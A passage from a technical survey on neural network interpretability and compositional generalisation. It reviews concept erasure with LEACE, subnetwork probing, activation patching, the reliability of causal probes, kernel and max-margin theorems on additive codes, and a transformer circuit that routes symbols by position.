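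| Command | Encoding | After LEACE | After setting the first number to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| jump twice | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| jump thrice | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| walk twice | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| walk thrice | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The average encoding is (2, 0) for "jump" and (−2, 0) for "walk", so $d = (4, 0)$. The overall average is (0, 0) and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d^\top \Sigma^{-1} = (1, -1), \qquad d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d = 4$$

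For "jump twice", the fraction in the formula is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so LEACE subtracts half of $d$ and gives (1, 1). "Walk twice" also becomes (1, 1), so the information about the verb has been removed. Setting the first number to 0 also removes the verb, but it deletes that number's information about "twice" and "thrice" too. The mean squared change is 5 for this method and 4 for LEACE.

A linear rule can still be useful when the averages are equal, because the theorem is about average loss, not accuracy. Suppose an encoding is a single number that is always 0 for "walk", while for "jump" it is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both verbs average 0, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But the rule "jump if the number is below −0.5" is right 87.5% of the time when the verbs are equally common, and a probe with a hidden layer could separate them perfectly. *Erasing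 the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about how well linear scores rank pairs of examples.

### Concept scrubbing

Later layers can rebuild an erased property, so Belrose and colleagues also developed concept scrubbing, which erases the property from every layer. The procedure fits LEACE to the first layer's encodings, applies it, and passes the altered encodings to the next layer. It then repeats these steps for each remaining layer. Fitting LEACE to all the layers in advance might not work, because each erasure changes the encodings that later layers compute.

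LEACE makes this practical because it removes very little. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, INLP deleted 360 directions and still left some readable information, while LEACE deleted 17. The choice of method also changed the conclusion. Erasing parts of speech did the most harm at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE, which did little harm before layer 8.

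Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B, a decoder-only model, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Scrubbing random directions had no effect. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24 bits per byte, so an experiment using only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

LEACE may also cause unintended damage. Scrubbing raised the error of Pythia-6.9B, another decoder-only model, from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting tokens by their frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than one that ignores context.

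### Erasing syntax from a Transformer

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka used concept scrubbing to test whether a sequence-to-sequence model uses syntax when it generalises. They trained a Transformer with three encoder and three decoder layers from scratch on 80,000 English sentences. The task was either translation into Japanese or semantic parsing, which turns the sentences into logical formulas similar to those in COGS.

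In training, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". Kumon and Yanaka tested two new patterns:

- The phrase modifies an indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".
- The phrase modifies a subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup".

They then looked for a subnetwork that handles the new sentences better than the whole network does. Their method, subnetwork probing, leaves the trained weights $\phi$ unchanged and learns a mask $m$ that keeps some of them and sets the rest to zero:

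$$\min_m\ \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L\big(f(x;\ \phi \ast m),\ y\big) + \lambda\, \lVert m \rVert_0$$

The first term is the network's error on a set of examples $D$, and the second penalises the number of weights kept. Kumon and Yanaka used one part of the generalisation set as $D$ and measured accuracy on the other part. The masks kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights in each layer.

| Task | Phrase modifies | Whole network | Subnetwork | Subnetwork, ordinary test |
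|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 | 99.8 |
| Translation | subject | 0.0 | 57.0 | 96.5 |
| Semantic parsing | indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| Semantic parsing | subject | 0.1 | 12.4 | 98.3 |

These are percentages of outputs that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs. The whole network scored at least 99.8% on the ordinary test set for both tasks. The 57.0% average for subjects in translation is unstable, with a standard deviation of almost 19 points.

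Kumon and Yanaka then erased syntax from the networks, separately for constituency (where each phrase starts and ends) and dependency (how words relate to each other). They also tried narrower erasures, such as removing only the labels for phrases that modify indirect objects.

For indirect objects, Kumon and Yanaka found that removing all constituency or all dependency information reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero, except when they removed dependency information in the translation task. The subnetwork therefore seems to need syntax. But removing only the constituency information about modified indirect objects reduced accuracy much less, and removing the equivalent dependency information reduced it even less. Kumon and Yanaka argue that these narrower removals should have reduced accuracy to zero if the subnetwork had a compositional solution. They conclude that it partly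 relies on a method that does not depend on syntactic structure.

Kumon and Yanaka report smaller drops in semantic parsing than in translation, but conclude that the models relied more on syntax in semantic parsing. This is confusing, because a smaller drop would normally suggest that they relied on it less.

The results differed for the subject pattern, where removing the constituency information about modified subjects lowered accuracy almost as much as removing all constituency information. Removing the information about modified direct objects improved accuracy considerably, especially in semantic parsing. Kumon and Yanaka think the subnetwork had overfitted to phrases that modify direct objects. That explanation fits T5's errors on COGS, where it treated a phrase after the subject as the start of the verb phrase.

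Kumon and Yanaka also followed the indirect-object pattern through 500 passes over the training data. Accuracy on the ordinary test set rose quickly, but generalisation improved slowly. In translation, the subnetwork kept improving until the end, although the whole network gained little. With syntactic information removed, the subnetwork's accuracy hardly changed after pass 200. They infer that the network learned its non-compositional method early and the part that uses syntax gradually. However, they trained a new mask for each stage, so the results don't show how a single subnetwork developed.

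### Did the mask find the solution or create it?

The mask was trained on part of the generalisation set, so the subnetwork's success doesn't count as success on unseen combinations. The same is true of Yao and Koller's probes. Choosing which of the many weights to delete could also create a new solution from parts that the network never used together.

Kumon and Yanaka reply that earlier work found subnetwork probing to have low complexity, meaning that the mask learns little of the task by itself. Their own results partly support them. The subnetwork for modified subjects in semantic parsing scored only 12.4%, and it should have scored far higher if a mask could produce any behaviour. This shows that the mask has limits, but not how much it contributes. Training masks on an untrained network, or on scrambled outputs, would measure that, much as a control task does for a probe.

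Another of their results did not involve a mask. They added training sentences in which relative clauses modify indirect and direct objects, as a hint that the two kinds of object take the same modifiers. The whole network's accuracy on phrases that modify indirect objects then rose by about 40 points in both tasks. When they scrubbed the syntactic information about those phrases, accuracy was only slightly better than without the hint, so the improvement depended on that information. The improvement also fits Moisio and colleagues' finding that "painting" phrases helped when they appeared in both subjects and objects.

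### Did the erasure remove the syntax and nothing else?

Kumon and Yanaka checked the erasure with a linear probe on the encoder's final layer. In almost every case, the probe labelled 0% of sentences entirely correctly. This is not conclusive, because a probe that labelled half the words correctly would get all of a ten-word sentence right only about once in a thousand, if its errors were independent. Comparing the accuracy on single labels with that of a constant guess would be a much better check.

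There were two exceptions, in which the probe still labelled up to 9.7% of sentences perfectly after the removal of all dependency information and up to 1.3% after a narrower removal. For a ten-word sentence, 9.7% corresponds to labelling about 79% of single words correctly. LEACE should leave a linear probe nothing to learn from the data used to fit LEACE, so perhaps the erasure did not carry over fully from those 9,000 sentences to others.

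A linear probe also can't detect nonlinear traces of syntax that remain after erasure. Kumon and Yanaka reply that removing all syntax reduced accuracy to almost zero, so most of the syntax that the network uses must be linearly encoded. This argument is reasonable for the full erasure, except for dependency in translation. It is less convincing for the narrower erasures, where accuracy remained well above zero. They take the remaining accuracy as evidence of a non-compositional method, but it could also come from nonlinear traces of the syntax they tried to erase.

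Even a perfect erasure might not have reduced accuracy to zero. In a grammar, the same rule attaches "in the room" to "girl" whether "the girl" is a subject or an object. A network that had learned this rule might lose little accuracy when a researcher removes only the information specific to indirect objects. Kumon and Yanaka also tried erasing modification in all noun phrases at once, which is a fairer test of a general rule, but their written argument relies on the narrower erasure.

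Scrubbing could instead have removed too much. To check this, Kumon and Yanaka trained a linear probe to translate each content word separately, which requires no syntax. Before scrubbing, the probe got every content word right in 88–90% of sentences. This fell to 81–89% after they removed constituency and barely changed after they removed dependency, so losing the words doesn't explain the near-zero accuracy. Other damage might still explain it, because Kumon and Yanaka did not test the removal of random directions, which Elazar and colleagues and Belrose and colleagues both did.

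The improvement on modified subjects is harder to explain as damage, because random damage would rarely make a network better at a task it was failing. This erasure probably removed something specific that was causing decoder errors.

### Replacing a value instead of erasing it

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, makes a more precise prediction than erasure. Suppose we think that part of an encoder's vector records which verb "twice" applies to, the first or the second. We can test this in three steps:

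1. Run the network on "run and look twice", where "twice" applies to the second verb, and store that part of the vector.
2. Run it on "jump twice and walk", but replace the same part with the stored one.
3. Check whether the output changes from JUMP JUMP WALK to JUMP WALK WALK.

Neither command has the output JUMP WALK WALK, so the network is unlikely to produce it by copying the output of either one. Interchange accuracy is the share of such pairs for which the output changes as predicted. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the underlying theory, in which an algorithm describes a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as changing the matching parts of the network. Soulos and colleagues swapped verbs in SCAN encodings in a similar way, but computed the new part from a formula.

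Kumon and Yanaka chose erasure because a suitable swap is hard to define for syntax. "The girl in the room" and "the girl" differ in words and length as well as structure, so a swap between them would change more than the structure.

### How reliable are these methods?

An intervention should change the target property completely and leave everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these completeness and selectivity. (This is not the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang.) They measure both with separately trained probes and combine them as a harmonic mean:

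$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}$$

The test case is BERT's choice between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property is the grammatical number of the subject (here "boy", singular), and the property to leave alone is the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb (here "keys", plural). The table gives results for four of the six methods at BERT's final layer.

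| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | replaces the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replaces the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP, but it pushes each encoding to the other side of the probes' boundaries rather than only deleting their directions. This reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing between two verb forms from 98.6% to nearly zero. The result is strong evidence that BERT uses the subject's number, because a network that had only lost this information could guess and be right about half the time, while BERT systematically chose the wrong form.

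No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods scored highest in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that its method achieved perfect completeness on two decoder-only models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and was more reliable than AlterRep and FGSM on nearly all the sets of sentences tested.

Erasure scores badly partly because of how Canby and colleagues measure completeness. They count an erasure as complete only if a probe then gives each answer a probability of 50%. In the earlier LEACE example, erasure moves both "twice" commands to (1, 1) and both "thrice" commands to (−1, −1). A probe trained on the original encodings would probably still predict "jump" for the first pair and "walk" for the second. It would be right only half the time, so the verb is gone. But if it gives its predictions a probability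 of 90%, completeness is only 1 − 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Canby and colleagues point out that no real sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so their probes never trained on anything like an erased encoding. The network's later layers did not either, and may treat an erased encoding as if it had a definite value. Tiwari and colleagues found something like this when they removed features from the decoder-only Gemma-2-9B. In one test on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False". They interpret this as the loss of evidence for "True". It also means that the model did not just become unsure and guess in both directions.

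Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE, so their scores don't apply directly to Kumon and Yanaka's experiment. The trade-off they found between completeness and selectivity probably still applies, because constituency labels correlate with word order and parts of speech, and removing information about one will disturb the others.

### A swap can work for the wrong reason

Replacing only part of a vector introduces another problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate. To copy the value along a direction $v$ of length 1 from input A to input B, a researcher computes

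$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

A layer could hold two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first is 1 for "jump" and −1 for "walk", but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both verbs, but changing it can change the output. The network gets the verb from elsewhere, as a number $c$ that is also 1 for "jump" and −1 for "walk", and outputs JUMP if $3h_2 + c$ is positive.

Copying the value along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a "jump" command, (1, 0), to a "walk" command, (−1, 0), gives the patched vector (0, 1). This raises the network's score from −1 to 3 − 1 = 2, so the network outputs JUMP. The first number supplied the difference between the commands, and copying along $v$ moved that difference into the second number, which the network normally leaves at 0. The changed output therefore doesn't show that $v$ is where the network stores the verb. Copying either number on its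 own changes nothing, so testing the numbers separately reveals the problem.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a decoder-only language model by searching for the one that changed the output most successfully. The model's task was to work out which of two people received something, and the direction lay in a layer that contributes little to that task. They argue that the problem is likely to be common in layers like this one, which lie between two parts of a network that pass a property along. However, they don't reject the method. They found another direction in the same task that passed further checks, and they think swaps are less prone to the problem in the main stream of activations that runs between layers.

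The SCAN swaps by Soulos and colleagues are less open to this objection because the team fitted its formula without using the decoder. Nothing in the fitting therefore favoured directions that can affect the output but normally go unused.

### Nonlinear maps can fit almost anything

Linear methods can miss properties that a network stores nonlinearly. To detect these, a test can apply a flexible nonlinear map to the encodings, make the swap in the new coordinates, and map back. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, this test can match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map.

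Two of the assumptions explain why. One is that the layer keeps different inputs apart, so a powerful enough map can identify the input and compute every variable of the algorithm from it. The other is that each possible output has some setting of the layer that produces it, so after a swap, the map back can produce a setting that gives whatever output the algorithm predicts. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

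This happens in practice too. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy using language models with random weights, on the task that Makelov and colleagues studied. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the Pythia series, which can't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues note that the problem does not arise if the map has to be linear. Deciding whether to require a linear map is like choosing between linear and more expressive probes, and comparing the results with those from an untrained network helps in both cases. In their experiments, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so the map's complexity is also informative.

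## Does generalising to unseen combinations require compositional representations?

An additive code might be sufficient for a network to generalise to unseen combinations, or it might be necessary. These are separate claims, and whether each is true depends on the task and on the readout that takes the code as input.

Suppose each input has two parts, both either 0 or 1, and the encoding is the sum of one vector for each part. A linear readout $f$ of this code adds a contribution from each part, so three of its outputs determine the fourth:

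$$f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(0,0)$$

If the readout is trained to fit $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(1,0) = f(0,1) = 1$, it outputs 2 for the unseen input (1,1). This is correct if the task is addition. But the same three examples also fit exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 only when exactly one input is 1, so the correct output for (1,1) would be 0. An additive code is therefore not sufficient to generalise correctly on every task.

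A nonlinear readout could output 0, but it would then get addition wrong. No learner can get both tasks right from these three examples, so whether a network "generalises compositionally" depends on which rule the experimenter intended.

### What fixed compositional encodings can compute

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) show that this limit remains even for models that can learn XOR when they train on all four inputs. Their theory covers kernel models, in which the encoding is fixed and gradient descent trains only a linear readout, starting from zero weights. They assume that the dot product of two encodings depends only on how many parts the inputs share, so "jump twice" must be as similar to "jump left" as it is to "walk twice".

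A code with one coordinate per word meets this assumption. The assumption still holds after the code passes through layers with random weights, if the layers are infinitely wide. Such layers also encode whole combinations, which lets the readout fit any training labels.

The limit on unseen combinations follows from a standard fact about these models. Their output is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training inputs:

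$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$$

With two parts, the similarity $K$ is $k_0$, $k_1$ or $k_2$, depending on how many parts the inputs share. An unseen combination $(z_1, z_2)$ shares at most one part with any training input, so $k_2$ never appears:

$$f(z_1, z_2) = k_0 \sum_i a_i + (k_1 - k_0)\Big(\sum_{i \text{ with } z_1} a_i + \sum_{i \text{ with } z_2} a_i\Big)$$

This is a constant plus one contribution from each part. Whatever the model learned about familiar combinations, it treats new ones additively.

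When an input has three or more parts, the model can also add a contribution for each smaller combination of parts that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. In one of their tasks, a context determines which of two features decides the answer. The test inputs contain new pairs of features, but every pair of context and feature occurred in training, so the model can in principle add the right contributions.

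An additive function, which scores a pair by summing one value for each item, cannot solve some tasks. Suppose a model learns that A matches B and B matches C, and has to infer that A matches C. If D and F belong to a different class, the model should score (A, C) and (D, F) high and (A, F) and (D, C) low. An additive function cannot do this, because it gives the first two pairs the same total score as the other two. It can order items, however, by giving each one a rank and subtracting one rank from the other.

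### Two ways to fail on tasks within reach

Even when an additive rule would work, the model may not learn it. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two reasons.

They call one the memorisation leak. Suppose the code in the opening example also has a coordinate for each whole combination. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the training data, so it spreads the weight over all the useful coordinates. The coordinates for whole combinations then account for part of each training output, but they contribute nothing to the prediction for a new combination. In this example the prediction for (1,1) falls from 2 to 6/7, which is wrong for both addition and XOR.

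Lippl and Stachenfeld derive the size of this effect for adding two numbers. The training set contains every pair in which at least one number comes from a chosen set of $p$ values, and the possible values and the chosen ones both average zero. Predictions for new pairs are then the true sum multiplied by

$$m = \frac{p\,s}{1 + (p-2)\,s}$$

Here $s$ is the relative strength with which the encoding represents each single part. When the encoding contains no whole combinations, $s = 1/2$ and $m = 1$. With $s = 0.4$ and $p = 1$, $m$ is 2/3, so the model outputs 4 for 3 + 3. With $p = 4$, $m$ rises to 0.89.

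The other reason is shortcut bias. In the hardest version of the context task, training leaves out every input where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. The context alone predicts the answer for two thirds of the remaining inputs, but it always points to the wrong category on the inputs left out. The simulated models scored either 100% or 0%, depending on how strongly the encoding represents pairs of parts.

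Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar behaviour in image networks that they trained in full on inputs made by joining pictures. Convolutional networks underestimated the sums of new pairs of handwritten digits, and more so when the digits were closer together. Three kinds of network, including Vision Transformers, scored below chance on the hardest context task. These experiments used only tasks that a conjunction-wise additive rule can solve, so they don't show that trained networks are limited to such rules.

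The theory also doesn't cover variable-length sequences, so it doesn't apply directly to SCAN or COGS. But it fits the finding that Yao and Koller's BART-based classifier failed on a held-out combination of verb tenses, since matching tenses is an XOR-like task.

### When additive codes are necessary

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh ask the reverse question in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They start from a model that generalises and work out what its encodings must be like. Their task is narrower than in the kernel theory, because the model only has to recognise each part of the input, such as the shape and colour of an object. They impose three requirements:

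- **Divisibility**: for every combination of parts, there is some region of the encoding space that the readout assigns to it.
- **Transferability**: a readout trained on any permitted training set recognises every part in every combination.
- **Stability**: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The proof assumes a fixed encoder, parts with two possible values each, and a linear readout. It also assumes that gradient descent with cross-entropy has reached the max-margin solution, the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. With $k$ parts, a permitted training set contains either any $2^{k-1} + 1$ combinations, or one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single part. With two parts, both rules give three of the four combinations.

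Under these assumptions, the encodings must be additive. Changing one part must also move the encoding at a right angle to the change for any other part. The main steps are easiest to follow with the verbs "jump" and "walk" and the modifiers "twice" and "thrice":

1. Train the verb readout on "walk thrice", "jump thrice" and "walk twice". A max-margin boundary always has at least one example from each class exactly at the edge of the gap, where the score is +1 or −1. "Jump thrice" is the only "jump" example, so it scores exactly +1.
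2. Other training sets make each of the other commands the only example of its verb. Stability requires the readout to stay the same, so every "jump" command scores +1 and every "walk" command −1. The same holds for the modifiers.
3. The readout's weights point along the shortest line between the two classes. From "jump thrice", this line leads to a point somewhere between "walk thrice" and "walk twice", so the modifier score can only stay the same or move towards "twice".
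4. Now train on "jump thrice", "jump twice" and "walk thrice". The shortest line leads from somewhere between the two "jump" commands to "walk thrice", so the modifier score can only stay the same or move towards "thrice". The readout has not changed, so both lines have the same length and direction. The modifier score therefore can't change along either of them, and both lines must run from "jump thrice" to "walk thrice".

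The same argument applies to "twice", so changing the verb always moves the encoding by the same amount in the same direction, which makes the code additive. Changing the verb doesn't affect the modifier score, so this movement is perpendicular to the modifier readout's weights, which point in the direction the encoding moves when the modifier changes.

The converse also holds in this setting. If the encodings are additive and the directions are at right angles, the readout recognises every part in every combination. This doesn't conflict with the XOR example, because XOR requires combining the parts, not just recognising them.

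### How much depends on stability?

Stability is a strong requirement, and correct answers alone don't need such a tidy code. Take these encodings:

| | thrice | twice |
|---|---|---|
| walk | (0, 0) | (1, 4) |
| jump | (4, 0) | (5, 4) |

The code is additive, but the directions for the verb, (4, 0), and the modifier, (1, 4), are not at right angles. Max-margin readouts trained on any three of the four commands still classify both parts of the fourth correctly. The boundary depends on which three are used. One training set gives the rule "jump if $4x - y > 8$", and another gives "jump if $x > 2$". Moving one of the encodings slightly would also make the code non-additive, without changing any answer.

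The theorem therefore describes what it takes for a model to be correct with the same confidence whichever training set is used. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that stability is an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. They also note that real encoders are trained once on one data set, whereas their theory assumes a fixed encoder with a readout that is retrained on many data sets.

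A further difficulty with sequence-to-sequence models is that the theorem treats any nonlinear layers before the final linear layer as part of the encoder. For a SCAN model, it would therefore constrain the vector just before the decoder's output, not the encoding of the command. The model's own encoder could use a very different code, which later layers convert into the form the theorem requires.

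### The correlation in vision models

Uselis and colleagues measured how close pretrained vision models come to an additive code. The models came from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from images with captions, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone. For each value of each part, such as "red" for colour, they averaged the encodings of all the images with that value. They then predicted each image's encoding by adding up the averages for its values, and calculated the R² of these predictions.

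Before doing this, they kept only the directions that linear probes for the parts used, and rescaled the encodings so that a few large directions didn't dominate. R² was 0.4–0.6 for the pretrained models and 0.12–0.42 for the random baseline. The pretrained models' directions for different parts were also closer to right angles, with an average similarity of 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder.

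On all three data sets in this comparison, models with a higher R² also had more accurate probes on unseen combinations. This held for training sets of many sizes. The untrained model had low R² and low accuracy.

The correlation fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it. Better models may have both a higher R² and more accurate probes for some other reason, such as more training data. The two measurements are also not independent, because the probes being scored also determine which directions count towards R². The accuracy is that of a newly trained probe, so it doesn't show how well the models themselves handle new combinations.

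The result also depends on the measure. On dSprites, one of the data sets used here, the reverse R² of Kutluozen and colleagues was higher for the untrained network. Uselis and colleagues discarded everything the probes did not use, which probably explains much of the difference.

### A condition on the computation

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a condition that doesn't involve linearity or angles. Li describes both the task and the network as graphs of steps, where each step computes a value from earlier ones. A network provably generalises, according to the theorem, if and only if it meets three conditions:

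- Its steps are connected in the same way as those of some correct procedure for the task.
- In training, each intermediate value in the network corresponds to only one value in that procedure, so the network has not merged values that the procedure keeps apart.
- The network uses no more distinct values at each step than the procedure does, so it has not split one value into several.

Each step of the correct procedure must also have received in training every input that it receives in the test.

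Li's example is the three-input function $(x_1 \oplus x_2) \oplus x_3$, where $\oplus$ means XOR. Two of the eight inputs are missing from training:

| $x_1, x_2$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | $x_3 = 0$ | $x_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | training | training |
| 0, 1 | 1 | training | training |
| 1, 0 | 1 | test | training |
| 1, 1 | 0 | test | training |

A network that first combines $x_1$ and $x_2$ could give each of the four pairs its own intermediate value. This would be enough to fit the training data, but the next step would never have received the value for (1, 0) together with $x_3 = 0$. If the network instead gives (1, 0) the same value as (0, 1), the next step has already learned the correct output from training on (0, 1) with $x_3 = 0$.

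To encourage this merging, Li added noise to the intermediate values and penalised large ones. The full model got every test input right in all 25 runs. Test accuracy was 0% when Li removed the two-step structure, the noise and penalty, or two of the training examples that force the intermediate values apart.

The two-input XOR at the start of this section is outside the guarantee, because the only step has never received 1 and 1 together.

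The theorem is more useful for showing that the condition is sufficient than for showing that it is necessary. The proof of necessity assumes that, in a provably generalising network, every step's test inputs occurred during training. The proof can then use the network's own computation as the correct procedure, which the network matches trivially. So the theorem doesn't require a network to follow the grammar a linguist would write. A network that violates the condition may still succeed, but without a guarantee.

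In SCAN's added-primitive split, the step that carries out "twice" never receives the encoding of "jump" during training. This suggests that the step should work on something that is the same for all verbs, such as the place where the action is stored. Another step could then retrieve the action from that place.

### A circuit that routes by position

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, found a trained network that works much like this. They studied a small sequence-to-sequence Transformer, with two encoder and two decoder layers, on a task where symbols change meaning from one problem to the next.

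In one problem, the input defines A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and gives an example of a function S: "B S D" means pink blue pink. The network must give the meaning of "A S B", which is blue red blue. In the journal version, *Circuit explained* (2026), the network trained on 10,000 such problems and then solved 94% of 2,000 new ones, which combined symbol and function definitions in ways that had not occurred in training.

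The network solves the example in three stages:

1. In the definition of S, it labels each output colour with the position of the symbol it came from. Pink comes from D in third position and blue from B in first position, so the output has the pattern third, first, third.
2. In the question, A is in first position and B in third. The network attaches these positions to red and blue.
3. For each output step, the decoder takes the next position in the pattern and copies the colour that now has that position. This gives blue, red, blue.

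All of this happens in attention heads, which move information between words. A head compares a query vector from one word with key vectors from others, and copies information from the words whose keys match best. In the last stage, the query encodes a position from the function's pattern and the keys encode positions from the question.

### How Tang and colleagues traced the circuit

They worked backwards from the decoder head that contributes most to the output, using a method called path patching. To test whether an earlier head matters to a later one, they ran the network three times:

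1. They ran it normally and stored all the activations.
2. They replaced the earlier head's output with its average, kept every other direct input to the later head at its stored value, and recorded how the later head's activation changed.
3. They put the changed activation into the later head and measured the effect on the network's output.

Changing one head at a time can miss redundant heads, because others still supply the same information. For most connections, Tang and colleagues therefore replaced every head except one, to see whether that head was enough.

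They then tested their explanation on questions like "A S B" by swapping the position information of A and B inside an early encoder head, leaving the decoder's queries unchanged. If the decoder matches colours by position, it should now attend to red where it had attended to blue, and vice versa. Its attention did switch in this way, while shuffling the positions at random had no such systematic effect.

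The swap had less influence on the final answers. Tang and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, but it should have fallen much further if this pathway alone produced the output. They attribute the smaller drop to other heads with a similar function, since removing any single head made little difference. The evidence that the network uses positions is strong, but the circuit they describe is only part of how it produces its answers.

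Nearly the same circuit appeared in a second network with three layers on each side. But the solution is inflexible. Writing "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced accuracy to chance, because the network always treats the second symbol as the function.

### Does the circuit contradict the theorems?

The circuit does not meet the assumptions of either the kernel theory or the theorem by Uselis and colleagues. The kernel theory assumes a fixed encoding and a trained linear readout, whereas this network learned its encodings and multiplies queries by keys. Multiplication lets it check whether two positions match, which no sum of separate contributions can do. Their theorem covers models whose final layer has to recognise every listed part of the input. This network only has to produce the next colour, so the theorem does not imply that its encodings must include a component for what S means.

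The circuit comes closer to Li's condition. A new problem contains new pairings of symbols, colours and functions, but the circuit's steps mostly handle familiar positions and colours. The network isn't a formal instance of the condition, because it makes errors and nobody has checked whether its intermediate values meet the other requirements.

The circuit does count against the looser claim that a network can apply a function to new arguments only if it has a vector for that function. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the function from the network's activations at every word position, and accuracy stayed at chance. They conclude that the network stores no explicit function vector. It still has reusable parts, because it represents position and symbol identity separately, but someone who thinks of S as a unit of meaning would have tried other parts first.

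A probe for the meaning of S fails here because no single vector needs to contain the whole pattern "third, first, third". Each output colour in the definition carries one position, and the decoder uses them one at a time. A better label for a probe would be the position each colour came from. Tang and colleagues found that the activations cluster by this position, and that disabling the heads that supply the position removes the clusters.

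In SCAN, "twice" means the same thing in every command, so a researcher could not train a probe for its meaning, only for whether the word is present. Testing for the meaning separately from the word requires a task like this one, where the same symbol stands for different functions in different problems.

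## Do measurements of representations predict accuracy on unseen combinations?

Theorems establish properties that an idealised network must have. A more practical question is whether researchers could predict which trained networks will handle unseen combinations by measuring the encodings of many of them.

Measurements of representations may not predict accuracy on unseen combinations. In *Information Structure in Mappings*, a doctoral thesis on measuring the structure of encodings, Conklin (2025) notes that properties of representations are hard to relate to behaviour. Conklin cites a 2021 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues for cases in which no existing measure of a model's internals predicted its behaviour.

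### What a convincing study needs

- **Many networks that differ in accuracy.** Runs that differ only in their random seed are the best source, because they share the same data and architecture. On COGS, such runs can differ considerably in accuracy.
- **A measure fixed in advance.** A researcher can choose among layers, distances and kinds of probe. If ten independent measures are all unrelated to accuracy, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will correlate with it at the usual 5% threshold.
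- **A control for common causes.** Better training data may improve both the encodings and the accuracy, without one affecting the other.
- **An intervention on the representation.** If a particular structure makes a network generalise, adding or removing that structure should change the network's accuracy.

One common cause is the overlap Pruthi and colleagues found between the functions computed in training and in the test. Models trained only on final outputs scored higher, up to roughly 80%, as more test chains shared a function with a training chain.

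This overlap is easy to underestimate. When Pruthi and colleagues counted two chains as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of inputs, models scored 84% on a split that supposedly had no overlap. When they lowered the threshold to 1%, the score fell to 4%. A study that compares networks trained on different data therefore has to measure the overlap, or it may attribute an effect of the split to the encodings.

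### Homomorphism error

A homomorphism is a map that preserves an operation. If a network's encodings formed one, combining the encodings of "jump" and "twice" in some fixed way would give the encoding of "jump twice". In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du measure how far a network is from this ideal. For a modifier $m$, such as "twice", and an expression $e$, the error at layer $\ell$ is

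$$\text{HE}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{(m,e)}\, \big\lVert \Phi_\ell(m(e)) - \star^m_\ell(\Phi_\ell(e)) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\Phi_\ell$ is the encoding at that layer, and $\star^m_\ell$ is a function that An and Du train for each modifier to predict the encoding of the modified expression. A second version measures the error for sequences joined by "then". For both versions, they train a linear, a bilinear and a small nonlinear function and average the three errors.

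Their language resembles SCAN but is simpler. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "look then walk" becomes LOOK WALK. They trained small decoder-only Transformers from scratch and tested them on expressions with 5 to 12 verbs. In most experiments, the training expressions had at most 2. The test is therefore closest to SCAN's length split, rather than the added-primitive split, which puts a known verb in a new context.

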